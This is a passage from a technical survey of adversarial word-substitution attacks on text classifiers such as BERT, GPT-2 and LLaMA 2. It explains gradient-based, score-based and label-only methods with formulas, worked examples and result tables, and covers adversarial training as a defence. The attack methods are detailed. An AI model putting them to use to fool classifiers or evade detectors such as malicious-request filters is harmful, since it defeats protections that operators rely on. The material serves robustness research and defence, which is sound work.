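For a word-level convolutional network, HotFlip required the two words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech. It also excluded stop words and replacements that were only different forms of the same word. Under these rules, it succeeded on only 41 texts with one or two replacements, 2% of the correctly classified reviews. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" changed the classification from negative to positive. The low figure is weak evidence of the gradient estimate's quality, because few words have any candidate under such strict rules. When Huang and colleagues later compared HotFlip with full enumeration on small convolutional networks, HotFlip found most of the synonym replacements that worked.

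The method is fast enough to use during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed letters in their training texts as the model trained and added the altered texts to the training data. To save time, they computed one gradient per text and made all the best changes at once, the shortcut that fails in case B. This training lowered the success rate of their beam-search attack from 98% to 69%. Training with random letter changes lowered it only to 96%, and training with small, random-looking shifts of the embeddings, which correspond to no real text, lowered it to 87%. The model remained vulnerable partly because it had trained against a weaker search than the one used to test it.

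### From a step to a real word

In an older approach, described in Singh's outline, the attacker moves a word's embedding along the gradient and then picks the real word nearest to the new point. This method carries over more directly from image attacks, where an attacker can add a little of the gradient to every pixel and still have a valid picture.

The relation between this method and HotFlip's estimate follows from a little algebra. Write *d* for the difference between a candidate's embedding and the original word's, *g* for the gradient and ε for the size of the step. The squared distance from the new point to the candidate is

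|*d* − ε*g*|² = |*d*|² − 2ε *d*·*g* + ε²|*g*|².

The last term is the same for all candidates, so the nearest word is the one with the largest value of

*d*·*g* − |*d*|²/(2ε).

The first part is HotFlip's estimate and the second is a penalty for distance. Suppose one candidate lies 0.5 from the original word and has an estimate of 0.2, while another lies 2 away and has an estimate of 1.0. With ε = 0.5, both candidates score below zero after the penalty, so the original word is still the nearest and stays in place. With ε = 1, the near candidate is chosen, with a score of 0.075. With ε = 10, the far one is chosen, with a score of 0.8. A short step thus tends to leave the text unchanged, and a long step can select a word far from both the original and the point the attacker was aiming for.

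*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses only the sign of the gradient for each entry of the embedding, which shows whether increasing or decreasing that entry would hurt the correct class. The method then searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the original word has the most similar pattern of signs. The embeddings had 128 entries, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, patterns, so even the best match among 10,000 words can disagree with the gradient in many entries.

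Comparing only the signs also ignores how much each entry matters. If the gradient is (2, 0.1, 0.1), a candidate that differs from the original by (−1, 1, 1) matches two of the three signs, while one that differs by (1, −1, −1) matches only one. HotFlip's estimate for the first is −2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −1.8, so this replacement should help the classifier. The estimate for the second is 1.8, which makes it the better choice, but comparing signs would select the first.

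Papernot and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network that classified film reviews. They made it misclassify all of the roughly 2,000 reviews by changing 9 words out of 71 on average. They had trained the network on these same reviews, and it was only 78% accurate on new ones, so the result is hard to compare with later results. The dictionary search also did not constrain meaning or grammar. In one case, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

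#### Keeping to synonyms

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) restricts the choice of replacement to near neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. For each synonym, the attacker projects the move from the original word to the synonym onto the direction of the gradient, then multiplies the length of that projection by the gradient's size. The product equals (*e*_*b* − *e*_*a*) · ∇_*i* *L*, HotFlip's estimate in its embedding form. The "projection" in the method's name refers to this operation, not to finding the nearest word.

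The attacker begins with a list of synonyms for each word of the original text. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient, makes the replacement with the largest estimated effect anywhere in the text, and checks the label. The lists stay fixed, which limits drift in meaning. The attacker may replace at most 25% of the words.

Wang and colleagues compared it with four other attacks on 200 AG News texts. They limited Papernot and colleagues' method to synonyms as well. Accuracies are in per cent, and times are in seconds for all 200 texts.

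| Attack | Convolutional network: accuracy | Time | Recurrent network: accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | – | 90.5 | – |
| Sign matching, synonyms only | 72.0 | 74 | 61.5 | 1,676 |
| Greedy search | 45.5 | 276 | 35.0 | 643 |
| PWWS | 37.5 | 122 | 30.0 | 28,203 |
| Improved genetic algorithm | 30.0 | 965 | 26.5 | 47,142 |
| Fast Gradient Projection | 37.5 | 8 | 31.0 | 29 |

Fast Gradient Projection was about as effective as PWWS and far more effective than sign matching, which also used gradients and synonyms. The genetic algorithm was more effective still, but took more than a hundred times as long on the convolutional network and more than a thousand times as long on the recurrent one.

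Some of these times probably depend more on how the methods were programmed than on the methods themselves. Greedy search needs more queries than PWWS on texts of this length, yet PWWS took 44 times as long on the recurrent network. Greedy search took 22 to 35 times as long as gradient-based search in this table, and that ratio is a safer guide to the time gradients save than the ratio for PWWS.

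The attack is fast enough to produce a new changed version of every training text as the model learns. Wang and colleagues trained their models on both the original and changed texts, and added a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the two. The recurrent network then classified 88% of the AG News texts correctly under PWWS, up from 30%, while its accuracy on the unchanged test set fell only from 92.6% to 92.0%. Without the penalty, the figure under PWWS was 84%, so most of the improvement came from the changed texts. Alzantot and colleagues had a much worse result when they added 1,000 texts from a finished attack to the training data. Those texts exposed the faults of one fixed model, whereas a fast attack can produce new texts as the model changes.

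### Using the gradient only to rank the words

A2T, short for "attacking to training", uses the gradient only to decide which words to attack first. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, defined the importance of word *i* as

*I*_*i* = ‖∇_*i* *L*‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at that position. If the model splits a word into several pieces, the word gets the average of their values. The attacker then tries listed synonyms for each word in this order, as TextFooler does, so A2T counts as enumeration.

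A2T ranks the words in a text with one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler queries the model once per word. On 1,000 IMDB reviews and a BERT classifier, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. When Yoo and Qi replaced its ranking with the gradient-based one, it took 8,760 seconds. This saving is larger than ranking's small share of TextFooler's queries would suggest, possibly because the new order also changes how many candidates the attack has to try. The complete A2T attack took 5,988 seconds. It also looks up synonyms in advance and replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder with a smaller one that needs a tenth of the memory.

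The size of the gradient at a position measures how sensitive the model is to any movement there, regardless of the candidates. In case A of the six-word example, let each word's embedding be its score. Changing any word's score by 0.1 has the same effect on the model, so all six words have the same importance, including "a" and "with". HotFlip's estimate ranks "grand" first because it includes the distance between a word and its replacement. Yoo and colleagues tested gradient ranking in their earlier benchmark, which a later section covers.

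For adversarial training, a fast and slightly crude attack can be enough. Yoo and Qi first trained a model normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, they attacked texts from the training set until the number of successful examples equaled 20% of the set's size. Attacking more than 20% did not reliably help. They could prepare the changed texts separately from training, so the two steps did not have to share one GPU's memory. The table gives the success rates of several attacks on BERT before and after this training.

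| Attack | IMDB: before | After | Short film reviews: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On long reviews, the training helped against attacks that were not used in training, including two that take their candidates from WordNet and HowNet. On short reviews, it made little difference to how well TextFooler or PWWS worked. The model's accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly on both datasets. A variant called A2T-MLM, which takes its candidates from a masked language model, lowered that accuracy by 0.9 points on IMDB and made the model a little more vulnerable to TextFooler. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of its candidates changed the meaning of the reviews, which left some training texts with the wrong labels.

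Researchers were still using gradient ranking in 2025 and 2026, for both attack and defence. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranks the words of an incoming text by gradient size, among other methods, to decide which words to examine for signs of an attack. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a detector of malicious web requests and reports that the detector has limited robustness against A2T-MLM, a gradient-based attack. The paper acknowledges that the changed requests may no longer be valid or carry out the original attack. It also warns against comparing A2T-MLM's query count directly with those of score-access attacks, because the count doesn't reflect the advantage of using the gradient.

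### Optimising all the words at once

HotFlip and Fast Gradient Projection make one replacement at a time. An attacker can instead give every candidate at every position a probability and use the gradient to adjust all the probabilities together. The result is a distribution over texts, from which the attacker can draw many texts.

Case B shows how this can help. Suppose that "great", "good" and "grand" each have a probability of one third, and so do "fine", "decent" and "okay". The attacker wants a low average sum over all the texts that the distribution could produce. A pair effect now contributes in proportion to the probability of the other word in the pair:

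- "good" contributes 0.7 − 1.1 × ⅓ = 0.33, and "grand" contributes 0.2 + 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.37.
- "decent" contributes 0.3 − 1.1 × ⅓ = −0.07, and "okay" contributes −0.1 + 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.07.

The gradient therefore favours "good" with "decent", the pair that flips the label, although the gradient at the original text favoured "grand" with "okay". An attacker who starts close to the original text will first move probability towards "grand", but can still recover. Once the probability of "decent" is close to 1, "good" contributes 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4, compared with 0.2 for "grand", so the probability moves to "good".

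#### GBDA

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built an attack on this idea and called it GBDA, for "gradient-based distributional attack". It works with *tokens*, the units that a language model reads, which can be whole words or pieces of words. For a text of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, the attacker keeps an *n* × *V* table of numbers Θ. A softmax, which makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, turns each row into the probabilities for one position:

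π_*ij* = *e*^Θ_*ij* / Σ_*v* *e*^Θ_*iv*.

At the start, the original token in each row has a value of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With 30,000 tokens, roughly the size of BERT's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. There is no list of candidates, so any token may replace any other. A text of 200 tokens requires a table of six million numbers, which Guo and colleagues call excessive.

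Drawing a token from these probabilities would break the chain of calculations that produces the gradient, because a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the drawn token the same. GBDA gets round this with the *Gumbel-softmax*. A known trick for drawing from a set of probabilities is to add random noise of a particular kind, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each and take the largest result. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the choice of the largest with another softmax:

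π̃_*ij* = *e*^((Θ_*ij* + *g*_*ij*)/*T*) / Σ_*v* *e*^((Θ_*iv* + *g*_*iv*)/*T*),

where *g*_*ij* is the noise and *T* is a temperature. Suppose that "great", "good" and "grand" have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that the noise happens to be 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3. "Good" then has the largest value. At *T* = 1, the result is a blend of 27% "great", 60% "good" and 12% "grand". At *T* = 0.2, it is 98% "good" and 2% "great", close to a real choice. The attacker mixes the embeddings in these proportions and feeds the mixture to the model. Because every step is smooth, a backward pass can show how each number in Θ affects the loss.

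The attacker then lowers a total of three terms:

𝓛(Θ) = average margin loss + λ_lm · (lack of fluency) + λ_sim · (loss of similarity).

The *margin loss* is max(φ_*y* − max_{*k*≠*y*} φ_*k* + κ, 0), where φ_*k* is the model's raw score for class *k* and *y* is the correct class. It reaches zero once a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's by κ, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further. The second term is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model.

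The third term is 1 minus the text's *BERTScore*. To compute this score, the attacker matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the changed text and averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight. The tokens are compared using vectors that depend on context, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences. Both terms are penalties, whereas most other attacks use pass-or-fail constraints, so the attacker may accept a less similar text if it lowers the margin loss enough.

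Guo and colleagues ran 100 rounds of optimisation per text with ten samples in each round, for a total of 1,000 forward and backward passes. Because a low average loss over blended tokens doesn't guarantee that a text of real tokens will succeed, the attacker then draws up to 100 complete texts from the final distribution and stops at the first one the model misclassifies.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. It reduced GPT-2's accuracy to between 2.9% and 7.6% on the same datasets. The score-access attacks available at the time left accuracy higher, but this attack had more freedom because it could use the whole vocabulary and had no fixed limit on the number of changes.

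Its examples show that this freedom can change the meaning. In one news item, the European Commission's "accession talks with Turkey" became the eurozone Union's "accession talks with Barcelona". In a test of whether one sentence implies another, the attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a sentence about the concentration of pesticides, and the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". Guo and colleagues count this as a success, but replacing "no" reverses the claim, so "contradiction" is no longer clearly the right answer.

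#### Drawing texts for another model

An attacker can draw unlimited new texts from a distribution, so they can optimise it on one model and try the samples on another, which only has to return a label. Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on a GPT-2 classifier and sent up to 1,000 samples per text to a BERT classifier. They compared the results with TextFooler and with BERT-Attack and BAE, two score-access attacks that get candidate words from a masked language model. Each table cell gives BERT's accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

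| Dataset | GBDA, from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8%, 107 | 10.6%, 213 | 13.0%, 419 | 12.6%, 357 |
| Yelp | 2.6%, 43 | 5.1%, 273 | 12.0%, 434 | 6.6%, 743 |
| IMDB | 8.5%, 116 | 11.4%, 454 | 24.0%, 592 | 13.6%, 1,134 |

GBDA left the attacked model with the lowest accuracy and used the fewest queries on all three datasets. On MNLI, another dataset for testing whether one sentence implies another, BERT-Attack needed fewer queries than GBDA. The same distributions also reduced the accuracy of three models related to BERT to between 12% and 17% on IMDB.

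The query counts omit the 1,000 passes through GPT-2, which use the attacker's computing time but which the target's owner cannot see. The attacker also needs a GPT-2 classifier for the same task, and how realistic that is will be discussed in a later section. The comparison is also flawed because at least TextFooler's IMDB figures may describe a different classifier. They are identical to those that Jin and colleagues published in 2019 for a BERT classifier with a starting accuracy of 90.9%, while Guo and colleagues list 93.0%.

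A weaker penalty for lost similarity made the samples transfer better but also changed them more drastically. Because the attack edits tokens rather than words, a few samples change when they are converted to text and back. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the model then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) also uses the Gumbel-softmax, but to optimise replacements for pieces of words, and it penalises changes that are easy to see. Gradients with respect to tokens can also guide changes to the prompts of general language models, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses GBDA in that setting.

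### Separating where from what

GBDA cannot directly limit how many words it changes. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this by deciding separately which words to change and what to replace them with. *PivotAttack* (2026), a paper on label-only attacks, names TextGrad as the more recent full-access method after HotFlip and GBDA.

The variable *z*_*i* is 1 if the attacker changes the token at position *i* and 0 if not. The variables *u*_*i*1 to *u*_*im* show which of *m* candidates replaces it. The attacker can change at most *k* tokens and must choose exactly one candidate per position. Hou and colleagues took the candidates from a masked language model and removed antonyms, stop words and words of the wrong kind.

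The attack relaxes both sets of variables to numbers between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw 20 complete texts from the current probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient for each text with respect to *z* and *u*, average the 20 gradients, and take a step that lowers the loss.
3. Move the variables back to the nearest values that respect the limits.

The third step gives the method its general name, *projected gradient descent*. Suppose that a text has three replaceable words, at most two may be changed, and a step leads to *z* = (0.9, 0.8, 0.6). These values add up to 2.3, which is over the limit, so the attacker subtracts 0.1 from each to get (0.8, 0.7, 0.5), which adds up to 2. The attacker is projecting onto the allowed probabilities, whereas the older step-and-project method looks for the nearest word.

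The loss combines a margin loss like GBDA's with a fluency penalty for replacements that are less likely than the original word under a masked language model. When a sampled text flips the label, its margin loss is zero, so only the fluency penalty remains. After 20 rounds, the attacker draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that succeeds. If all fail, the attack restarts from a different random point, up to ten times.

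Drawing real texts in every round keeps the gradient based on inputs that could occur, and pair effects can appear whenever a sample contains both words. Without this step, the success rate fell by 6 to 14 percentage points.

#### How much does the gradient add?

Hou and colleagues used the same method to generate candidates for TextGrad, HotFlip and a greedy search with word importance ranking, so these comparisons are more informative than most. The figures are percentage success rates against BERT. MNLI, RTE and QNLI consist of sentence pairs.

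| Attack | Access | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, TextGrad's candidates | full | 56.1 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.1 | 49.3 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | score | 87.8 | 88.2 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| TextFooler | score | 82.8 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | score | 86.0 | 82.9 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| GBDA | full | 85.7 | 93.4 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
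| TextGrad | full | 93.5 | 94.1 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 74.5 |

TextGrad beat greedy search by 2.5 to 14 points when both used the same candidate replacements. Hou and colleagues claim that TextGrad leads every other method by at least three points in nearly all settings, but their BERT results don't support this. TextGrad was less than a point ahead of GBDA on MNLI and slightly behind Bayesian optimisation on AG News.

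HotFlip did far worse than greedy search, although both used gradients or scores from the same model to choose among similar candidates. Against two other transformers, it succeeded on only 23% and 18% of SST-2 reviews. A single linear estimate therefore seems a poor way to choose replacements in these networks, at least when the candidates come from a masked language model and may be far from the original word. Fast Gradient Projection had matched PWWS using much the same estimate, but on smaller networks and with close synonyms. Full access to the model helps most when the attacker uses the gradient repeatedly, including to revise earlier choices.

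TextGrad's relative advantage over greedy search was largest when few changes were allowed. When at most 5% of the words in an SST-2 review could be changed, TextGrad succeeded in 31.6% of cases and greedy search in 18.0%. At a limit of 30%, the rates were 95.8% and 90.1%. This fits TextGrad's design, since choosing the right positions matters more when fewer can be changed.

TextGrad's texts also scored better on fluency than those from greedy search. But Hou and colleagues measured fluency with a large version of GPT-2, and TextGrad had already used GPT-2 to select its final text, so the measure favours TextGrad.

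The gain in success took more computing time. On SST-2, TextGrad needed 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 1.0 for TextFooler, 1.7 for BERT-Attack, 9.4 for Bayesian optimisation and 11.4 for GBDA. Guo and colleagues described GBDA's running time as similar to BERT-Attack's, but GBDA took almost seven times as long in this test. One start of TextGrad involves 20 × 20 = 400 forward passes and 400 backward passes. A ranked search with 50 candidates for each word of a seventeen-word review takes at most 17 × 51 = 867 forward passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient doesn't necessarily save any work on short texts.

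Hou and colleagues also trained BERT on texts that TextGrad changed during training, with five rounds per text instead of 20. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 50.6% under the full TextGrad attack and from 16.0% to 33.9% under TextFooler. A model trained against TextFooler instead reached 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler but only 16.0% under TextGrad. Training against the stronger attack, TextGrad, thus gave broader protection, but it lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 93.1% to 80.4%, while training against TextFooler lowered it to 88.2%.

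## What remains possible when the model returns only a label?

In case A of the six-word example, 25 of the 26 changed texts return "positive". Greedy search found the remaining one by comparing sums. An attacker who sees only labels has no sums to compare, and so has no reason to prefer "grand" to "movie". Word importance ranking also fails. The review still scores 0.6 without "great", and deleting any other single word also leaves it positive, so the attacker has nothing to rank the words by until some text flips the label.

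### Change many words, then restore them

Most label-only attacks start by replacing many words with random synonyms until the label flips. They then restore the original words one by one, keeping each restoration that leaves the label flipped.

Eight of the 26 texts replace all three replaceable words. In case A, one of them flips the label, so an attacker who sends the eight in random order needs (8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4.5 queries on average to find it, compared with 13.5 for all 26. Restoring any of the three original words then brings back "positive", so all three replacements stay. In case B, two of the eight flip the label, and the average falls to 3 queries. If the attacker finds "A good movie with decent acting", restoring "great" or "fine" brings back "positive", but restoring "film" leaves the label negative. The result is "A good film with decent acting", which greedy search missed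 even with access to the scores.

*TextDecepter* (August 2020) and *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (December 2020) each claim to be the first label-only attack on text classifiers. The second paper set the pattern for most later attacks. Its attacker takes up to 50 neighbours per word from the counter-fitted embeddings, keeps those with the same part of speech, and replaces words in random order, querying the model once after each replacement. This stage ends when the label flips or 30% of the words have changed.

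The attacker first tries restoring each original word separately and discards any restoration that undoes the label change. A sentence encoder ranks the remaining restorations by how similar they make the text to the original, and the attacker applies them in that order until the next one would undo the label change. With *k* replaced words, the two stages take at most 3*k* queries, or about 190 for an IMDB review of 215 words.

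On IMDB, with BERT as the target, the first text that flipped the label differed from the original in 20.1% of its words on average. Restoring original words alone reduced this to 6.0%. However, restoration can only undo changes that the random first stage made, so it cannot find a flip that needs some other word.

### Genetic search with similarity as fitness

The same paper continues with a genetic search. In Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, the fitness of a text is the probability the target model assigns to the wrong class. With label-only access, fitness is instead the text's similarity to the original, which the attacker can compute without querying the target. The attacker uses the label only to decide whether a text may stay in the population.

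To mutate a text, the attacker tries changing one replaced word back to the original. If the text no longer flips the label, the attacker queries the target with every synonym in that position and keeps the most similar text that still flips it. After crossover, the attacker discards the children that don't flip the label. The population has 30 texts, and the search runs for at most 100 rounds, with at most 25 mutations per position.

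On IMDB, the full method replaced only 3.1% of the words. The genetic search without the restoration stage replaced 4.2% and took at least five times as long.

The paper reports no query counts, but they can be roughly estimated from its settings. After restoration, an IMDB review has about 13 replaced words. If the attacker mutates each word 25 times and sends up to 51 texts per mutation, the attack takes up to 13 × 25 × 51, or about 16,600 queries. The attacker could avoid many of these and get the same result by sorting the synonyms by similarity first and stopping at the first one that keeps the label flipped.

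The attack left BERT with 1.1% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, which uses the model's scores. This doesn't show that labels are as good as scores, because TextFooler rejects replacements whose similarity to the original, measured by a sentence encoder, is too low, whereas the genetic search maximises similarity without requiring a minimum. On SNLI, the genetic search's texts had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the originals. In one of the paper's SNLI examples, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, and the model's answer changed from "implied" to "neither", which is arguably correct for the new pair.

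### Estimating a direction from labels

Maintaining a population of texts takes many model queries. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) instead works with a single flipped text and adapts the idea of a gradient. It represents each replacement as a vector from the original word's embedding to the new word's. These vectors form a *perturbation matrix* with one row per word, where a row of zeros means the word hasn't changed.

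The attacker can't compute the gradient of the target's loss, so the search optimizes an objective that the attacker defines. This objective combines the similarity of the whole text to the original, the closeness of each new word to the one it replaces, and a penalty on the number of changed words. The target's label again determines which texts count as successful attacks.

A standard way to estimate a gradient without computing it is to nudge the input in random directions and measure what happens:

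*ĝ* = (1/*m*) Σ_*k* [(*J*(*P* + *σu*_*k*) − *J*(*P*)) / *σ*] *u*_*k*,

where *P* is the matrix, *J* is the objective, *u*₁ to *u*_*m* are random directions and *σ* is the size of the nudge. If one nudge makes the text more similar and another makes it less similar, the estimate points along the first and away from the second. A nudge that loses the flip shows the attacker where not to go, at the price of a query.

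As with full access, choosing the step size is a problem. A step too small to change the nearest word gives the attacker no information, while a large one can jump to an unrelated word. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem and converts back and forth between real replacements and continuous vectors during the search.

*HQA-Attack* (2024) calls such gradient estimates unreliable. Its attacker goes through the positions one at a time and tests a direction with a single intermediate synonym instead of querying the whole list. *TextHacker* (2022) does not estimate a gradient. Its attacker keeps a table of word importance, updates it after each change according to whether the label flipped, and uses it to guide a local search. With 500 queries per text, its success rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than TextHoaxer's on three datasets, and 10 to 13 points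 higher than that of the genetic search.

### LBA: sampling with a memory of past flips

LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, combines a record of past flips with Metropolis-Hastings sampling. The attacker starts with the same flip-then-restore stage. In each later round, the attacker picks one of the replaced words at random, proposes a random synonym for it, and runs an acceptance test before sending the text. The attacker computes the acceptance probability from earlier answers and the text itself, so a rejected proposal uses no queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues' sampler needs queries to compute that probability.

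The weight of a proposed text *x*′ is the product of two numbers:

π(*x*′) = *A*(*x*′) · *Q*(*x*′).

*Q* measures quality, with weights of 0.50 on the reduction in changed words since the first flipped text, 0.25 on similarity, 0.15 on grammar and 0.10 on fluency. In the printed formula, the fluency term is larger for less fluent texts, which is presumably a mistake.

*A* estimates how likely the change is to flip the label:

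*A*(*x*′) = *e*^*f*(*j*) / Σ_*t* *e*^*f*(*t*),

where *j* is the position that the proposal changes and *f*(*t*) counts the label-flipping texts found so far in which position *t* differs from the original. Suppose that the latest change was at a position with a count of five, and the attacker now proposes a change at a position with a count of three. The ratio of the two values of *A* is *e*⁻² = 0.14. If the texts are equally good otherwise, the attacker sends the new one about one time in seven. When a query does flip the label, the attacker updates the counts and again tries to restore original words.

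#### Does the sampler converge?

Guo and colleagues claim that their sampler inherits the convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings sampling because it meets the necessary condition as its statistics accumulate. They don't prove this, and their description of the method gives several reasons to doubt it.

The usual convergence guarantee assumes fixed weights, but LBA's weights change with every flip. A sampler that adapts as it runs can still converge, but typically only if its adjustments shrink over time. LBA's adjustments need not shrink, because one extra flip at a position multiplies its weight relative to another's by *e*, or about 2.7, however many flips have already been counted. Using each position's share of the flips instead of the raw count would make the adjustments shrink.

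The weight also depends on which position the attacker changed last, so the same text can have different weights and no single distribution over texts can match them. The attacker changes only positions that already differ in the first flipped text. Guo and colleagues say that sampling in theory covers all combinations of positions, but after the first stage the attacker cannot reach most of the candidate space.

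The correction for the proposal is wrong too. The attacker draws synonyms uniformly, so a replacement and its reverse are normally equally likely to be proposed, and their probabilities should cancel. Guo and colleagues instead use a formula based on similarity. As printed, it multiplies the acceptance ratio by *e*^(0.8 − 0.9) = 0.90 when a proposal raises similarity from 0.8 to 0.9, which slightly discourages an improvement.

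LBA can still be a reasonable search, because an attacker with 50 queries can use the acceptance test as a rule of thumb for saving queries. Guo and colleagues' ablation suggests that the record of flips helps. When they used quality alone in the test, 21.8% of the accepted texts flipped the label, compared with 28.8% for the full method. They say the ablation allowed 100 queries, but the full method's quality figures are identical to their main results for 50, so the two versions may have had different budgets.

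#### Results

Guo and colleagues gave all the label-only attacks the same first stage, so the attacks have identical success rates and differ only in the quality of their texts. The table shows the percentage of words replaced in attacks on BERT, at the smallest and largest budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | Queries | Success (%) | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
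| Short film reviews | 50 | 91 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| | 150 | 95 | 24.1 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| AG News | 100 | 78 | 39.3 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 14.3 |
| | 300 | 88 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97 | 34.2 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| | 600 | 100 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87 | 22.9 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 4.2 |
| | 1,000 | 93 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

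LBA's lead is large at the smallest budgets and on long texts. On short texts it shrinks quickly as the budget grows. With 150 queries per short film review, LBA's texts had an average similarity of 0.874 to the originals, the same as HQA-Attack's to three decimal places. Guo and colleagues used 500 texts per dataset and report no measure of spread, so ties like this one don't show which method is better.

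TextFooler, which has access to scores, succeeded on only 14% of the short reviews within 50 queries, while the label-only attacks succeeded on 91%. The gap comes from what counts as success, since the label-only attacks may keep as many changes as they need. They start by replacing words at random, whereas TextFooler uses about 20 of its 50 queries to rank words and then makes a few careful replacements.

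Guo and colleagues also attacked general language models, with 50 queries for each short film review and 200 for each Yelp review:

| Target model | Short reviews: success (%) | Words replaced (%): LBA | Best rival | Yelp: success (%) | Words replaced (%): LBA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 89.6 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 12.9 | 27.9 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.6 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 74.7 | 9.8 | 23.0 |
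| "GPT-4o" | 71.7 | 19.8 | 31.8 | 50.7 | 22.3 | 31.4 |

LLaMA 2 and Vicuna both date from 2023. The third row is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues give the model's full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech model, which would be an odd choice for classifying reviews. Whichever model they used, a successful attack on it replaced more than a fifth of the words in a Yelp review, or over 30 words in a review of average length.

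Changes on that scale are easy to notice. To turn one restaurant review from positive to negative for LLaMA 2, LBA changed the description of the service from "top notch and prompt" to "top buttocks and expeditious". Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the short reviews changed with 50 queries. It gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's, compared with 91.5% of the untouched reviews. It rated only 38% of LBA's texts as fully understandable, which was still the highest share among the five attacks.

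### Starting from the original text

*LimeAttack* (2023) argues that starting with random replacements that flip the label limits the rest of the attack, because the attacker then needs many queries to repair the text. Its own attack starts from the original text instead, so it must find the important words without scores.

LimeAttack estimates each word's importance using LIME, a method for explaining a model's decisions. The attacker removes random groups of words, records the label each time, and fits a simple local model that predicts the label from which words are present. Each word's weight in this model is its importance score, and a beam search then tries listed synonyms for the most important words. The local model only has to approximate the target model around one text, unlike the full surrogate models in the next section.

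The method gives information only if some of these shortened texts flip the label. In the six-word example none do, because removing words never brings the sum below zero. The attacker gets the same label every time, so the method assigns all the words equal importance.

#### PivotAttack's bandit search

The fitted model in LimeAttack scores words separately. *PivotAttack*, from March 2026, looks for a *pivot set*, a small group of words that together keep the prediction from changing. For a set *S*, let *p*_*S* be the probability that the label stays the same when the attacker keeps the words in *S* and randomly masks others. The attacker starts with an empty set and keeps adding the word that gives the highest *p*_*S*, until it passes a threshold of 0.85. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the attacker added "great" first, but the set passed the threshold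 only after "character" was added. The attacker then replaces these words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.

Estimating *p*_*S* for every possible set would take too many queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts in few pulls. Each candidate set is a machine, and each pull is a query with a randomly masked text, which counts as a win if the label stays the same. The attacker keeps a range of plausible values for each set and makes further queries where the ranges leave the choice unclear. The idea comes from Anchors, an explanation method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also built the search-and-replace rules described earlier.

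After *N* pulls with an observed share *p* of unchanged labels, the lower end of the range is the smallest *q* for which

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) < *β*/*N*.

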